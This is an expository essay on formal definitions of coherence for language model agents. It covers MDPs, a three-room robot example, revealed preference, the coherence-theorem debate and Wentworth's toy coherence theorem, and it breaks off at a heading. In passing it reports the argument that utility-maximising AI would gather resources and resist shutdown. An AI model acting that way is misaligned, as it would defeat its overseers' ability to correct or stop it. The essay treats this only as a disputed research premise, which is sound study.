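# Formal definitions of coherence for language model agents, and whether they tell models apart

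## Sequential decisions and what a definition of coherence should do

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when a single goal or a fixed ranking of outcomes could account for all its choices. Someone who swaps an apple for a pear, then the pear for a plum, and then pays a coin to swap the plum for the original apple has made three choices that no ranking of the fruit can explain. Researchers in AI safety have tried to turn this idea into exact definitions for artificial agents. Many of those agents are now language model agents, in which a model that generates text also browses the web, runs code and carries out projects over many steps. The definitions differ widely, and the same behaviour can pass one and fail another.

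Much of the interest in coherence comes from arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes an argument that advanced AI will tend to consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and that considerations of coherence explain why. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates two hypotheses. Under one, the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximises some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent favours it. Under the other, AI systems will behave more and more like that as their abilities rise well beyond the human level. Some formal work assumes this kind of behaviour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, models its agent as an expected utility maximiser,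 which picks the course of action with the highest average utility over the possible results. How far such work applies to actual language models depends on whether they behave that way, and nobody can check that without first defining what would count as a failure.

### A robot in three rooms

Most of the definitions use a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by scoring what they do. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) lists the five parts of an MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. The next state depends only on the present state and action.

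Consider a delivery robot in a building with three rooms, the Dock, the Hall and the Lab. At each step the robot can stay where it is or try to move from the Dock to the Hall, from the Hall to the Lab, or from the Lab back to the Dock. The door from the Hall to the Lab sticks, so that move succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot in the Hall. The other moves always succeed.

A policy, written π, gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each state. "Move until you reach the Lab, then stay" is a policy. With two choices in each of three rooms, there are eight policies without randomness. The reward function makes some policies better than others. Suppose every step that ends in the Lab earns 4 and every other step earns nothing. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = ½, a reward counts in full on the first step, for half on the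 second and for a quarter on the third. A robot that stays in the Lab forever therefore collects 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8.

The agent's task, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formulates it, is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The value function V(s) is the best such sum that any policy can achieve from state s onward, here with the discount included. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

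V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For an action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The value of state s is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions. The numbers for the three rooms are as follows.

| Room | Q for staying | Q for moving | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ½ × 6 = 3 | 3 |
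| Hall | ½ × 6 = 3 | 0.6 × (4 + ½ × 8) + 0.4 × (½ × 6) = 6 | 6 |
| Lab | 4 + ½ × 8 = 8 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | 8 |

The optimal policy is to move in the Dock, move in the Hall and stay in the Lab. We find the value of any other policy by replacing the maximum with that policy's choices. *SORREL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that the resulting equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. For example, the policy of always staying has a value of 8 in the Lab and 0 in the other two rooms.

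A reader can check the Bellman equation room by room. If the Hall's value were changed to 10, moving would be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 and staying would be worth 5, so the 10 must be wrong. Finding the error doesn't require simulating the robot's whole future. The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases his notion of coherence on this kind of local check in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). If every small part of a table of values satisfies a local relation, an agent that follows the table gets the best result over the whole run. Wentworth's values come only from the state at the end, with no reward on the way, and his result depends heavily on that restriction.

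### Imperfect choice and the distance between policies

An optimal policy never errs, and few real agents are like that. A softmax policy makes better actions likelier without making them certain. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it in the usual form:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

The number α sets how strongly the policy favours the better action. At α = 0 the robot chooses each action with probability 0.5, and as α grows its behaviour approaches the optimal policy. With α = 1 and the values in the table, it moves with probability 0.82 in the Dock and 0.95 in the Hall, and stays in the Lab with probability above 0.99. It errs most often in the Dock, where the two actions differ least in value.

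Some definitions also need a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The usual choice is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, for which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the formula

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) log [ r(z) / s(z) ]

and a reading in terms of surprise: it is the mean excess surprise of an observer who expects s when the draws really come from r. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Take the softmax robot's choice in the Dock (0.82 and 0.18) as r and a fair coin as s, and the divergence is 0.22 with natural logarithms; exchange the two and it is 0.26. If s gives no probability at all to an action that r sometimes takes, the divergence is infinite, which can happen whenever one compares an erratic agent with a strictly optimal one.

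### Revealed preference and circular choices

The robot's reward function was given, but an observer of a real agent often sees only its behaviour and has to infer its preferences from that. Economists do this through revealed preference. If an agent chose one option when another was available, they count the choice as a preference for the first. "Preference" in this sense describes a pattern of choice and implies nothing about inner wishes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes evaluating language models with tests from this tradition.

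With the reward removed, a robot that always moves picks the Hall over the Dock when it is in the Dock, the Lab over the Hall when it is in the Hall, and the Dock over the Lab when it is in the Lab. (The sticking door doesn't change this, since a gamble between the Lab and the Hall beats the Hall only if the Lab does.) As preferences between rooms, these choices form a circle. A robot that always stays produces the same circle in the opposite direction, and Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a policy of that kind as its test case. Numbers assigned to the rooms can fit either robot only if all three are equal.

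Decision theorists object to such circles partly because they are expensive. An agent with circular preferences, Levine points out, will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may select against it. Behind this stands a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It has four conditions:

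- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: its preferences contain no circles;
- continuity: small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals;
- independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, and its preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

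Whether a set of choices is circular depends, however, on how the observer describes the options. The essay *What do people mean when they say that something will become more…* (2025), which asks what it means to be closer to a utility maximiser, describes a person who prefers to hold a red apple in odd hours and a green one in even hours. A trader could charge for every swap, but paying looks irrational only if we assume that the person cares about money and does not simply like different fruit at different times. One commenter replied that a railway that takes a passenger to work each morning and home each evening is not exploiting anybody. The robot that always moves might likewise be a night watchman whose aim is to make the rounds. Any formal test has to specify beforehand whether the preferences are about rooms, single steps or whole histories.

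### Coherence, capability and acceptable goals

People discussing AI often conflate coherence with capability, which is success at tasks, and with having goals that humans would accept.

A coherent agent can have bad or unintended goals. In Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. A robot that reliably goes to the Dock is as coherent as one that reliably goes to the Lab, whichever room its owner intended. Andrews notes that a model satisfying every axiom of expected utility acts on some well-defined beliefs and utility function, but that "both could be terrible".

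Capability is harder to separate from coherence, because incoherent behaviour often looks like incompetence. Levine also imagines a pizza drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. It pursues its goal consistently and sets the pizza down in traffic, so its choices are coherent but its performance is bad. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) studies models that revise their predictions as data arrive, and counts a model as coherent when its way of revising agrees with its current predictions. By this definition, a model can predict accurately at every input and still be incoherent. This incoherence has practical effects. Some rules for choosing the next data agree when a model is coherent, but they picked different data on a substantial share of decisions for every approximate model in the study.

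The words "rational" and "incoherent" add to the difficulty because each is used in more than one sense. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a thin sense of "rational", in which a system is rational as long as it works properly, from a sense that concerns whether internal states such as beliefs fit together. In the thin sense, a capable system is rational by definition, so there is no need to investigate whether capability brings coherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) criticises a study from the AI company Anthropic for shifting between a technical definition of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning.

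### Three questions and four test agents

There are three questions to ask of any proposed definition. The first is whether some policy fails it. A criterion that every policy in an environment passes, or that every policy fails, is trivial there, because the verdict is known without looking at the agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out the objection that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. For a related reason, every language model passes some tests under a popular way of modelling text generation, which treats all the text so far as the state.

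A useful measure of coherence has to give different results for different models, by more than the noise between runs. A criterion can exclude many imaginable policies and still give every existing model the same score. The evidence on how much existing models differ is mixed. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sums up earlier evaluations as showing that frontier models, the most advanced ones, are imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers, though their beliefs and implied preferences can diverge from what they do. Andrews reads recent work as showing that rationality varies substantially across models. Both may well be right, for different tests and different sets of models.

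A difference in coherence scores should also show something beyond task skill. Suppose that one scored robots by the Lab reward they collect. The scores would differ, but a robot that heads for the Dock and stays there would score 0 when it starts at the Dock, however consistent its behaviour, because the score measures only skill at one task. A coherence measure that rises and falls with ordinary test results may also be measuring only task skill. To rule that out, one would need to compare models of similar skill, or find something that the measure predicts and the task scores do not.

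Four simple agents give these questions something definite to work on:

- The constant agent always takes the same action. In the three rooms it always stays, or always moves; as a language model, it prints the same word whatever the prompt.
- The random agent chooses between its actions with equal probability at every step.
- The single-goal agent competently pursues one goal. It goes to the Lab and stays there.
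- The context-dependent agent competently pursues different goals in different contexts. On days when a red lamp is on it goes to the Lab and stays; on other days it does the same with the Dock.

Most people would want a definition to rate the single-goal agent above the random one. It is less clear how it should rate the constant agent. Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it falls short of norms that apply to it, and arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster. A robot that always stays resembles the toaster, but staying is also the right policy for a robot that starts in the Lab and whose goal is to be there.

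The context-dependent agent is the hardest of the four to judge, and probably the closest to language models in everyday use, which write a poem for one person and repair code for the next. An observer who records only the room will see this robot stay in the Lab on some days and leave it on others, and may conclude that it acts partly at random. If the state also includes the lamp, there are six states instead of three, and the same behaviour is optimal for a single reward function that gives reward for the Lab when the lamp is on and for the Dock when it is off.

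## Why being optimal for some reward rules nothing out

The simplest way to define coherence with an MDP is to call a policy coherent if some reward function makes it optimal. Given an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor, but no reward, a policy π passes if some reward function gives V^π(s) = V\*(s) in every state s. Here V^π(s) is the value of following π from s onward, and V\*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s. Although this definition allows the agent no mistakes, every policy passes in every environment, because the observer chooses the reward after seeing the behaviour.

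### Two rewards that fit any behaviour

One proof uses a constant reward. If every step gives the same reward c whatever the robot does, every policy has a total discounted reward of c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With c = 4 and γ = ½, this is 8 from every room. Since no policy does better than any other, all of them are optimal, including the random one.

A constant reward may seem like cheating, because an agent that is indifferent to everything has no goal. The other proof avoids indifference. Pay the agent 1 whenever it takes the action that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following π then earns 1/(1 − γ) in total, and any departure loses one step's reward with no way to make it up. For the robot that always moves, moving is worth 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 in every room and staying is worth 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Its circular tour is now the only optimal policy. (If a run can end early, an agent might depart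 from π once to keep the run going and collect more. Charging 1 for each departure and paying nothing otherwise removes that temptation.)

Randomising policies are a partial exception. If it is optimal for a robot in the Dock to choose randomly between moving and staying, then both actions must be equally good there, so always choosing either one is also optimal. A randomising policy can be optimal for some reward, but it can never be the only optimal policy.

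The constant reward is a familiar nuisance in inverse reinforcement learning, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it, tries to extract a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let R list the reward for being in each state, and rename the actions so that the policy always takes action 1. With P₁ and Pₐ as the tables of transition probabilities for action 1 and for another action a, and I as the identity matrix, the condition is

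(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of following the policy from each state, so the condition holds when switching actions never leads to better states on average. If R is constant, all states have the same value and the left side is zero. Constant rewards therefore fit every policy, and inferring a reward from behaviour requires a further rule for choosing among the candidates.

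A similar construction assigns utilities to trajectories, which are complete histories of states and actions. If every history that π could produce has utility 1 and all others have utility 0, π is certain to obtain the maximum. This holds even for agents whose choices depend on the whole history so far, such as a robot that stays in the Dock on its first visit and leaves on its second.

### The dispute over utility maximisers

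These constructions became important in AI safety because of an argument by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its first premise is that agents that violate the conditions of coherence follow dominated strategies, which leave them worse off in some respect they care about and better off in none, like the trader who pays to get the original apple back. Its second premise is that strong and general optimisation will remove such behaviour wherever the waste is easy to spot. Yudkowsky concludes that we should not expect to predict any violation in a sufficiently optimised agent, which will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Others add that such a maximiser will gather resources and resist shutdown.

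Rohin Shah objected to that further step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose a robot only twitches, its motors following a fixed list of random numbers. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that rates exactly those twitches above everything else. We therefore cannot infer whether an agent will gather resources just from knowing that it maximises some expected utility. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed AI, but holds that the theorems alone cannot show that they will. Predicting goal-directed behaviour also requires a premise about what the AI will care about.

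Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asked what the preferences should be about and found problems with both obvious answers. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If preferences are about trajectories, the traveller may simply like round trips, and no behaviour is incoherent. Preferences could instead be about the state of the world at one moment, with a fixed utility for each state and choices that satisfy the Bellman equation. The round trip is then incoherent if the traveller could have stayed put.

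But preferences about momentary states exclude some ordinary aims. An author may want at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment has to contain the evidence that this happened. Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the trip. If those differences count, the traveller has not gone in a circle, and every series of choices is coherent again. Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions but still stands by the broad argument.

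The point about sunburn is most damaging to predictions about the real world. It matters less in a constructed test, where the experimenter decides what the states are and the robot's Dock is the same state on every visit.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes Yudkowsky's first premise. Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from four axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

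The remaining argument uses a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it began with. Thornley argues that an agent can avoid this loss without having complete preferences. For example, an agent might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even when someone adds a dollar to the egg. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap, and following it never means acting against a preference, as long as the agent knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead. Johan Gustafsson, who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, replied that an agent holding the album has no reason to care what was on offer earlier. Thornley answered that this objection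 is about what rationality requires, while the claim about AI is about what advanced systems will do.

Shah can be right that every agent maximises some expected utility, and Thornley that an agent with incomplete preferences maximises none, because they start from different information. Shah's observer sees only behaviour and may invent any utility function over histories. Thornley takes the options (eggs, albums and dollars) and the agent's attitudes to them as given. With the options fixed, choices can reveal incomplete preferences. For example, an agent that will swap the egg for the album or the album for the egg, but won't give up the album for the egg plus a dollar, is not simply indifferent between the egg and the album.

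Several people replied that Shah had refuted a claim nobody intended. Yudkowsky's examples of circular trading are circular only if utility depends on what the agent holds, rather than on histories. Shah agreed that this was the intended reading, but answered that the argument then rests on intuition about what AI systems will care about and no longer follows from the mathematics alone. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning scores strategies by their later outcomes, so training will penalise those that run in circles. That prediction is plausible, but it concerns how companies train their systems, and researchers can test it by experiment.

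Another reply makes the restriction exact by grouping together all trajectories that no optimisation process in our world would treat differently, and letting utility depend only on the group. Nobody selects for one precise sequence of twitches, so no permitted utility function singles it out. However, it is difficult to specify the groups. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but appeals to simplicity, since calling a twitching robot a utility maximiser makes the description longer without improving its predictions.

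Grace argued against Shah that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This can be true even if the arguments rule nothing out. AI Impacts gives an example of how such a force might work. A creature starts out indifferent to buying red balls at any price between 10 and 15 blue ones. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of exactly 12 than to develop a strong desire for the jumble of purchases it used to make. Grace's claim is about the direction in which agents change, and it needs a measure of degrees of coherence.

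### When the reward may depend only on the state

The proof works by rewarding π's own actions, so it needs a reward that depends on actions. If the robot's reward in the three-room example depends only on which room it is in, two policies are optimal only when all the rooms have equal rewards. Always moving is optimal only if each room's value is no higher than the next room's, and always staying is optimal only if it is no lower. Because the rooms form a circle, either condition makes all three values equal, which requires equal rewards. Each of the other six deterministic policies is optimal for some unequal set of room rewards.

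Two of the eight policies, always moving and always staying, fail if we exclude the constant reward, because the building is a loop. In a corridor with no way back from the Lab to the Dock, always moving would be optimal for a robot rewarded only for being in the Lab, and always staying would be optimal for one rewarded most in the Dock, less in the Hall and least in the Lab.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied a milder restriction, under which rewards may depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. A single deterministic policy still passes the test, at least in the states it can reach, so they asked whether a reward can make every policy in an acceptable set optimal and every other policy worse. They give an example where no reward can. It has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if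 it uses each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat one action are optimal as well.

The context-dependent robot has the same problem when the observer leaves out the lamp. A reward that makes both its Lab policy and its Dock policy optimal from every room must make moving and staying equally good in the Dock and in the Lab, so it also makes the endless tour optimal. Abel and colleagues give another example, in which a robot on a grid may choose any direction but must keep moving in it. If the state is only the robot's position, any reward that makes all four straight-line policies optimal also makes aimless wandering optimal. If the state also included the previous direction, a reward for repeating it would express the task.

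These failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and under nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share that did have one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. It sometimes helps to require only that the acceptable policies rank above the bad ones. If three of the four policies in the two-state example are acceptable and only the one that uses the second action in both states is bad, no reward makes exactly those three optimal, but a slightly lower reward for the second action ranks all three above the bad one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some reward with several components, so the restriction applies only when the agent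 has a single scale of value.

How policies compare also depends on where the agent starts. Abel and colleagues compare policies by their value from the starting state, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) repeats their example of two policies that no reward can rank differently under this comparison, because they differ only in a state that neither reaches. By that standard, a robot that starts in the Lab and never leaves its current room is as good as the single-goal robot, which would also stay in the Lab. Only a test that places the robots in the other rooms can tell them apart.

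### Excluding indifference

Excluding constant rewards is not quite enough. Suppose the state includes the lamp, which the robot cannot affect. A reward of 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off is not constant, but every policy is still optimal for it. A better rule requires the policy to be the only optimal one. The table gives the results for the four test agents in the three rooms.

| Agent | Optimal for some reward | Only optimal policy for some reward on actions | Only optimal policy for some reward on states |
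|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always stays or always moves) | yes | yes | no |
| Random | yes | no | no |
| Single-goal | yes | yes | yes |
| Context-dependent, lamp left out of the state | yes | no | no |
| Context-dependent, lamp included | yes | yes | yes |

This rule removes the constant reward while discarding almost none of the possible goals. If we draw reward functions from a continuous distribution, for example by giving each room a random number between 0 and 1, ties between optimal trajectories occur with probability zero.

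The choice of distribution is still subjective. Suppose that an agent either cares about a room or does not, and that each room's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All three rooms get the same reward in two of the eight cases, so complete indifference has probability ¼. Real agents may well be indifferent to most of what they affect, but a continuous distribution assigns zero probability to such indifference.

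Near-ties cause a further problem for any test that allows small mistakes. Dividing the Lab's reward of 4 by a million leaves the optimal policy unchanged but puts every policy within 0.000008 of the optimal value. A test that accepts anything within 0.00001 of that value will pass all eight policies again. A tolerance for error is therefore meaningful only if the test also fixes the scale of the rewards.

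## Coherence as pursuit of some final outcome

Every policy is optimal for some reward because the observer may attach reward to whatever the agent does at each step. John Wentworth proposes to prevent this by setting all reward along the way to zero and giving value only to the state at a fixed final time T. A policy then has final-outcome coherence if it is optimal for some assignment of values to the final states in which the values are not all equal. Wentworth suggested the restriction in a discussion of *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (dx26, 2024), which defines coherence differently. He developed it in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024) and *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024).

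Without intermediate rewards or discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, t) = max over actions of V(s′, t+1)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. The value of a state now depends on the time, since an agent with one turn left can achieve less than an agent with ten. At the end, V(s, T) is simply the value of finishing in s.

### The number game

Wentworth's example is a game played with a whole number from 0 to 99. The player has ten turns and on each turn chooses one of four operations:

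- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Each number is worth some amount if the game ends on it, and the numbers along the way don't count. To play well, the player can work backwards from the last turn, filling in a table, or cache, with the value of every number at every time.

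From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. Whatever the final numbers are worth, a correct table must therefore satisfy

V(23, 5) = max { V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6) }

If the four entries on the right are 40, 55, 31 and 62 and the entry on the left is 70, an observer can tell from these five entries alone that something is wrong, without knowing the goal. The whole game has 1,000 such checks, one for each number at each of the ten turns.

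The goal enters only through the final values. Suppose the player has one turn left and holds 23. If each number n is worth n, the player should go to 70, and V(23, 9) = 70. If n is worth −n, so that smaller numbers are better, the player should go to 22, and V(23, 9) = −22. The values and the best moves differ, but both tables satisfy the same equation, which depends on what the operations can do and not on what the player wants.

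If a table passes every check and its last column matches the final values, a player who always moves to the highest entry for the next turn gets the best possible result.

This depends on the ban on intermediate rewards. In reply to a reader's question, Wentworth explained that if such rewards are allowed, any table can be justified by working backwards from the last step and solving the equation for the reward. One solution sets the reward for each step to V(s, t) − V(s′, t+1). Adding the value of the next state then always gives V(s, t), so even a table of random numbers passes.

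*Coherence of Caches and Agents* compares the cache to an agent's learned values. Some reinforcement learning methods train a neural network to estimate values, and people learn to value things that are useful for their goals. Either process can store a wrong value. For instance, someone may come to treat spreading a slogan as very important even though it serves nothing else they want.

Wentworth's claim that a system whose values fail the checks does not maximise any utility function over final states is slightly too strong. Adding 5 to every entry for turn 6 breaks the equations but changes no decision, because the player only compares entries for the same turn. An agent with a faulty table has miscalculated but may still choose well. Many agents have no readable table, so an observer usually has to test the policy instead.

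### Two rules for ties

The observer tests a policy by asking whether any table that satisfies the equations would explain its choices. The answer depends on how the agent may choose between options of equal value, and Wentworth considers two rules. Under the strict rule, the agent must take the option with the highest value and choose at random if several tie. The lenient rule also requires an option with the highest value but lets the agent break ties in any way.

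Take an agent that gives up a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, although it could keep what it has each time. If it never randomises, the strict rule allows no ties, so its choices require

V(carrot) > V(cookie), V(pizza) > V(carrot) and V(cookie) > V(pizza)

Together these make the cookie worth more than itself, so no table fits.

Under the lenient rule, each > becomes ≥. The three inequalities can then all hold, but only if the carrot, the pizza and the cookie have the same value. If these are the only outcomes, the values are constant and the policy fails. If the agent can also end up with a salad, the salad may have a different value and the policy may pass. Under this rule, a circle of choices always reduces the range of goals that could explain a policy, but it does not always make the policy incoherent.

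Under the lenient rule, constant values fit every policy, so the observer has to exclude them separately. The strict rule excludes them for agents that never randomise, but an agent that always chooses at random still passes, because constant values make every option a tie.

The strict rule also excludes many competent agents when they have time to spare. Suppose the sticking door in the three-room building is repaired, and the single-goal robot is in the Hall with two turns left. It can go to the Lab now and stay there, or wait one turn and still reach the Lab in time. Because these options tie, the strict rule requires the robot to choose between them at random, so a robot that goes straight to the Lab breaks the rule. With the sticking door, the same robot satisfies the rule, because waiting lowers its chance of getting through. A robot that goes straight to the Dock as its goal breaks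 the rule even with the sticking door, because the move from the Lab to the Dock always succeeds and can be delayed.

### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and David Lorell use the lenient rule in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They assume that actions are deterministic, that the agent sees the full state, and that its choice can depend only on the state and the time. They prove that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value, and that these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

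The paper's example for the first part is an agent that can get from any state to any other in one step, but whose policy is always to stay where it is. When it stays in state S, it turns down every alternative, so S must be worth at least as much as each of them. The same is true of every other state, so all the states must have the same value.

The general proof has five steps.

1. Given some final values, compute V(s, t) backwards from the end. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value available.
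2. Suppose that at time t−1 there are two states, and that from either one the agent can move to A or to B. If the policy chooses A from one of them, V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t). If it chooses B from the other, V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t). The two values must be equal.
3. Let F(A, t) be the final state that the policy reaches from A. Since the policy is optimal, V(A, t) is the value of F(A, t), and likewise for B. The final states F(A, t) and F(B, t) must therefore have the same value.
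4. Equalities chain. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. If the chain covers every final state, only constant values fit and the policy fails.
5. If the chain does not cover every final state, sort the final states into groups whose members must be equal. The remaining choices between groups cannot form a circle, since a circle would have made those groups equal too. The groups can therefore be put in order, with each chosen group above the groups that the policy rejects in its favour. Numbering them in that order gives non-constant values for which the policy is optimal.

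Step 5 depends on counting longer circles as inconsistent. The robot that always moves never makes opposite choices between the same two rooms, because no two rooms offer it the same pair of options. But its last move completes the circle described earlier, so all three rooms must have equal values and the robot fails, as does the robot that always stays.

The proof involves no trader and no payments, so it avoids the usual objection to money-pump arguments, that nobody will actually try to exploit the agent. Wentworth and Lorell also think it answers the objection that any system maximises some utility function. In their view, coherence concerns utility over specific things, here the final state, and is a meaningful condition when an agent acts now to influence something far in the future. If an incoherent agent maximises anything, its goals must be mostly short-range.

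### How much the theorem excludes

The theorem proves that some policies fail, but in many environments very few do. Suppose that a player of the number game never finishes on 37, whatever the starting number, and that 37 has a value of 0 and every other number has a value of 1. The player always gets 1, so the policy is optimal for the goal of finishing anywhere except on 37, which is not a constant goal. The same argument works for any final state that a policy never ends in. When the same states are available at every time, a deterministic policy can fail only if its last move can reach every state from some state.

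Most arbitrary policies pass this test because they happen to avoid at least one final state. With three states, each reachable from every other in one step, 6 of the 27 possible combinations of last moves cover all three, so 22% of deterministic policies fail. With ten such states, 0.04% fail. Reporting which final states must have equal values is more informative than reporting only whether a policy passes.

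Allowing for small mistakes makes the test even weaker. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the proof extends to policies within some margin ε of the best achievable value. An inconsistent choice between A and B then shows only that their values differ by at most ε, and the margins add up over several turns. This answers the objection that coherence theorems apply only to perfect agents. But the margin can also allow agents that should fail the test to pass, even if we fix the scale by setting the value of the worst final state to 0 and the best to 1.

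With the door repaired and two turns left, the robot can reach any of the three rooms from any other. A robot that always stays where it is loses the full 1 if it starts in the worst room for a given goal. A robot that acts at random does better. If the goal is to end anywhere but the Dock, it fails at most half the time with two turns left, and about a third of the time with many turns left. In a similar loop of 100 rooms, with many turns left, it would end in any particular room about 1% of the time, so a test with a margin of 0.02 would pass it on the goal of avoiding that room. A test with a margin therefore also needs to restrict the goals, for example to reaching one particular state.

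### Ngo's variant with shortest paths

Final-outcome coherence does not distinguish an agent that goes directly to its goal from one that wanders about and arrives on the last turn. Richard Ngo, replying to Wentworth's original suggestion, proposed a variant that does. He imagined drawing a boundary around a part of the environment with no rewards, so that only leaving it earns anything. Each way out is a terminal state, where the run ends. For a deterministic policy, the observer lists the terminal states that it ever goes to and asks three questions:

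- When the policy goes to a terminal state, does it always take the shortest path?
- For every two of these states, is there some number k such that the policy always goes to one of them unless the path to the other is at least k steps shorter?
- Do these comparisons rank all the terminal states?

The observer can work backwards from the terminal states, recording for each state which terminal states it can reach and how long the paths are. Ngo expected a practical measure to allow a few contradictions.

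The number k is how much further the agent will go for a better outcome. With a discount factor of ½, an exit worth 4 is as good as an exit worth 1 that is two steps closer. The agent should therefore choose the exit worth 4 if it is one step further away than the other, and the exit worth 1 if the difference is three steps. A discounted reward also requires these trade-offs to add up. If A is worth two extra steps over B, and B is worth one extra step over C, then A should be worth three extra steps over C. Ngo's questions require only a ranking, so passing them is somewhat easier than being optimal for a discounted reward.

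Ngo also noted that an agent can be coherent even if it goes to different terminal states from different starting points, because several terminal states may be almost equally good. This reverses the judgment about the robot that always stays. If settling in a room counts as reaching a terminal state, this robot always chooses the nearest one, which is the right policy for an agent that likes all rooms equally and wants to finish quickly.

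### The four test agents

The table gives the results for the three rooms when the door has been repaired and several turns are left. For Ngo's variant, a room becomes terminal once the robot stays in it.

| Agent | Lenient rule, constant values excluded | Strict rule | Ngo's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always stays | fails | fails | passes |
| Constant: always moves | fails | fails | never reaches a terminal state |
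| Random | fails | passes | fails |
| Single-goal | passes | fails | passes |
| Context-dependent, lamp left out of the state | fails | fails | fails |
| Context-dependent, lamp included | passes | fails | passes |

The strict rule passes only the random agent, which is close to the opposite of what most people would want. The lenient rule and Ngo's variant both separate the single-goal agent from the random one. They give different results for the robot that always stays, because only Ngo's variant allows an agent to care about time.

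The robot cannot affect the lamp, so values that depend only on the lamp would again make every policy optimal. The table's lamp entries therefore require values that differ between rooms under the same lamp setting.

A reader of the post gave a similar example with two doors and two prize rooms. An agent that enters by the front door goes to Prize Room A, and one that enters by the side door goes to Prize Room B, though both rooms can be reached from either door. This policy cannot be optimal if one prize is better than the other. But both trips can be optimal if the state also records which door the agent used and going straight on earns a bonus, because reaching Room A from the front door and reaching it from the side door are then different outcomes. Wentworth agreed with this analysis. The test can rule out behavior only where different routes lead to the same state, which never happens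 in some common models of text generation.

### Objections to the restriction

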